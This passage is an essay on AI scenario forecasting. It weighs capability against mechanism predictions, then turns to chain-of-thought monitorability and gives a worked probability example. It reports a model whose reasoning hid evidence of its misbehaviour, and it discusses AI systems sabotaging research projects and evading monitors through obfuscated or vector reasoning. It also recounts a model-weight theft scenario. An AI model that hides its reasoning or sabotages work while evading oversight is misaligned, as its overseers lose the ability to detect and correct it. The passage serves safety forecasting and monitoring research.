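So far, capability predictions haven't consistently held up better than mechanism predictions. In *AI 2027*, growth in computing power, counted here as a mechanism, has mostly been on schedule, while progress on the coding benchmark was well behind. In "Situational Awareness", the predictions about capability and computing power were both on track. In *What 2026 looks like*, one capability prediction held up even though its proposed mechanism didn't, but another mechanism prediction was right.

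This comparison is unfair to capability predictions in one way. Growth in computing power was already a strong trend when Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team extended it, and they could look up which data centres companies planned to build. The mechanisms that would be hard to guess, such as neuralese and models that never stop training, are predicted for 2027, so nobody can score them yet. The team wrote that its forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extended straight-line trends. A good score so far is therefore weak evidence about the later predictions. The clearest failures in all three works concern what people and governments would do, which fits the record of the science-fiction writers.

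### Mechanisms that a safety plan depends on

Some mechanisms belong in an AI scenario because they determine whether a safety plan would work. The best example is reasoning that people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), describes it as an opportunity for AI safety that could easily be lost. The group included Kokotajlo and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, by OpenAI's Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), calls readable reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy, because it lets people catch misbehaviour by overseeing how a model reasons.

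The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better than those that see only its actions, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly easy to monitor. Researchers had worried that models might become harder to monitor as training changed and models grew, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains. OpenAI then found that its Astra model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Astra still writes out a chain of thought, so reasoning can become less useful to overseers without neuralese. That favours the broad version of the *AI 2027* prediction over the narrow one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses 25 expert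 interviews to identify other ways oversight could get worse.

How companies train models matters for a similar reason. If the leading model changes every day, as in *AI 2027*, the results of a safety test soon apply to a model the company has replaced. A law that requires testing before release would need to require it at some other point, such as after a certain amount of further training. Readers would not see this problem in a scenario that gave only the date when AI can do research.

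The effect of limiting chips depends on how much computing power AI development needs, and for what. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes how the AI Futures Project changed its timeline model in August to simulate the leading company's training run. The model had previously let better algorithms take effect without a new training run. The change made the fastest leaps to superintelligence less likely in the model, and it lets the team estimate what would happen if governments restricted computing power.

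The scenario could omit other mechanisms without losing much. OpenBrain's AI becomes a superhuman coder partly through iterated distillation and amplification. The company gives a model extra time or many copies of itself to produce better answers, trains a new model to produce such answers directly, and repeats the process. If another method had produced the same ability in the same month, almost nothing later in the story would change. A mechanism is worth including if replacing it with a rival would change later events or anyone's decisions.

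How much mechanism is useful also depends on the reader. In *AI 2027*, spies steal a model by copying about 4 percent of it from each of some 25 servers, at roughly one gigabyte a second. Each piece is about 100 gigabytes, so copying it out of the building takes under two minutes. A theft is very unlikely to happen exactly this way, and most readers could skip these details, but a security engineer could use them to check whether the company's alarms would detect such a theft.

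### A scenario with branches

Scenario writers in other fields often describe several paths instead of committing to one. The think tank CFG contrasts Kokotajlo's single story from 2021 with sets of scenarios, such as Shell's on energy and those climate scientists use for future societies. These sets cover more possibilities, but they usually come without probabilities, which makes them hard to prove wrong. An AI scenario could instead follow one main path of dated capability predictions, and branch, with probabilities, only where a mechanism changes what people should do.

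Here is a short example with invented numbers. The spine has two forecasts:

- By the end of 2027, an AI agent will complete at least half of 20 new software projects that would each take a skilled engineer a month (0.75).
- By the end of 2028, an AI system will match or beat expert teams on at least 15 of 30 new AI research projects (0.50).

The branches describe the reasoning of the first system to pass the research test. The third column gives the chance that the company's monitors would catch the system if it sabotaged a project.

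| Branch | Probability if a system passes | Chance that monitors catch sabotage | Chance of the warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes out its reasoning, mostly faithfully | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| It writes out reasoning that hides or omits important steps | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| It reasons in vectors | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The overall chance that monitors would catch the sabotage is the average of the catch rates weighted by the branch probabilities, or 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.52. A forecast based only on the story about vectors would have been 0.10, and one based only on the story about faithful English would have been 0.80.

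The warning sign comes from a test in mid-2028. Evaluators give the leading model tasks where they can tell whether it cheated. One monitor sees the model's actions and any written reasoning, and another sees only the actions. The sign appears if, out of every 100 cheats, the first monitor catches fewer than 10 more than the second. The last column of the table shows how likely this is on each branch.

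The chance of seeing the sign is 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90, or 0.435. If it appears, the probability of faithful reasoning falls from 0.45 to 0.045 ÷ 0.435, or about 0.10. The probability of hidden or missing steps rises from 0.35 to 0.48, and the probability of vectors rises from 0.20 to 0.41. The chance of catching sabotage drops to 0.32 if the sign appears and rises to 0.68 if it doesn't. The two forecasts in the spine barely need to change in either case.

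This test separates readable from unreadable reasoning, but it gives little evidence about which kind of unreadable reasoning to expect. To find out, the evaluators could ask the company whether its model passes anything other than text from one step to the next. The remedies differ. The company might respond to misleading English by no longer rewarding reasoning that merely looks good, but if the reasoning is vectors, overseers will need tools that can interpret the inside of the model.

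An author can include only a few branches, because five mechanisms with two options each would produce 32 stories. Scoring them is straightforward, though. If no system passes the research test by the end of 2028, the second capability forecast is wrong and the branches are untested. The author can then change the date and keep the branches, which is much less work than rewriting a full narrative.
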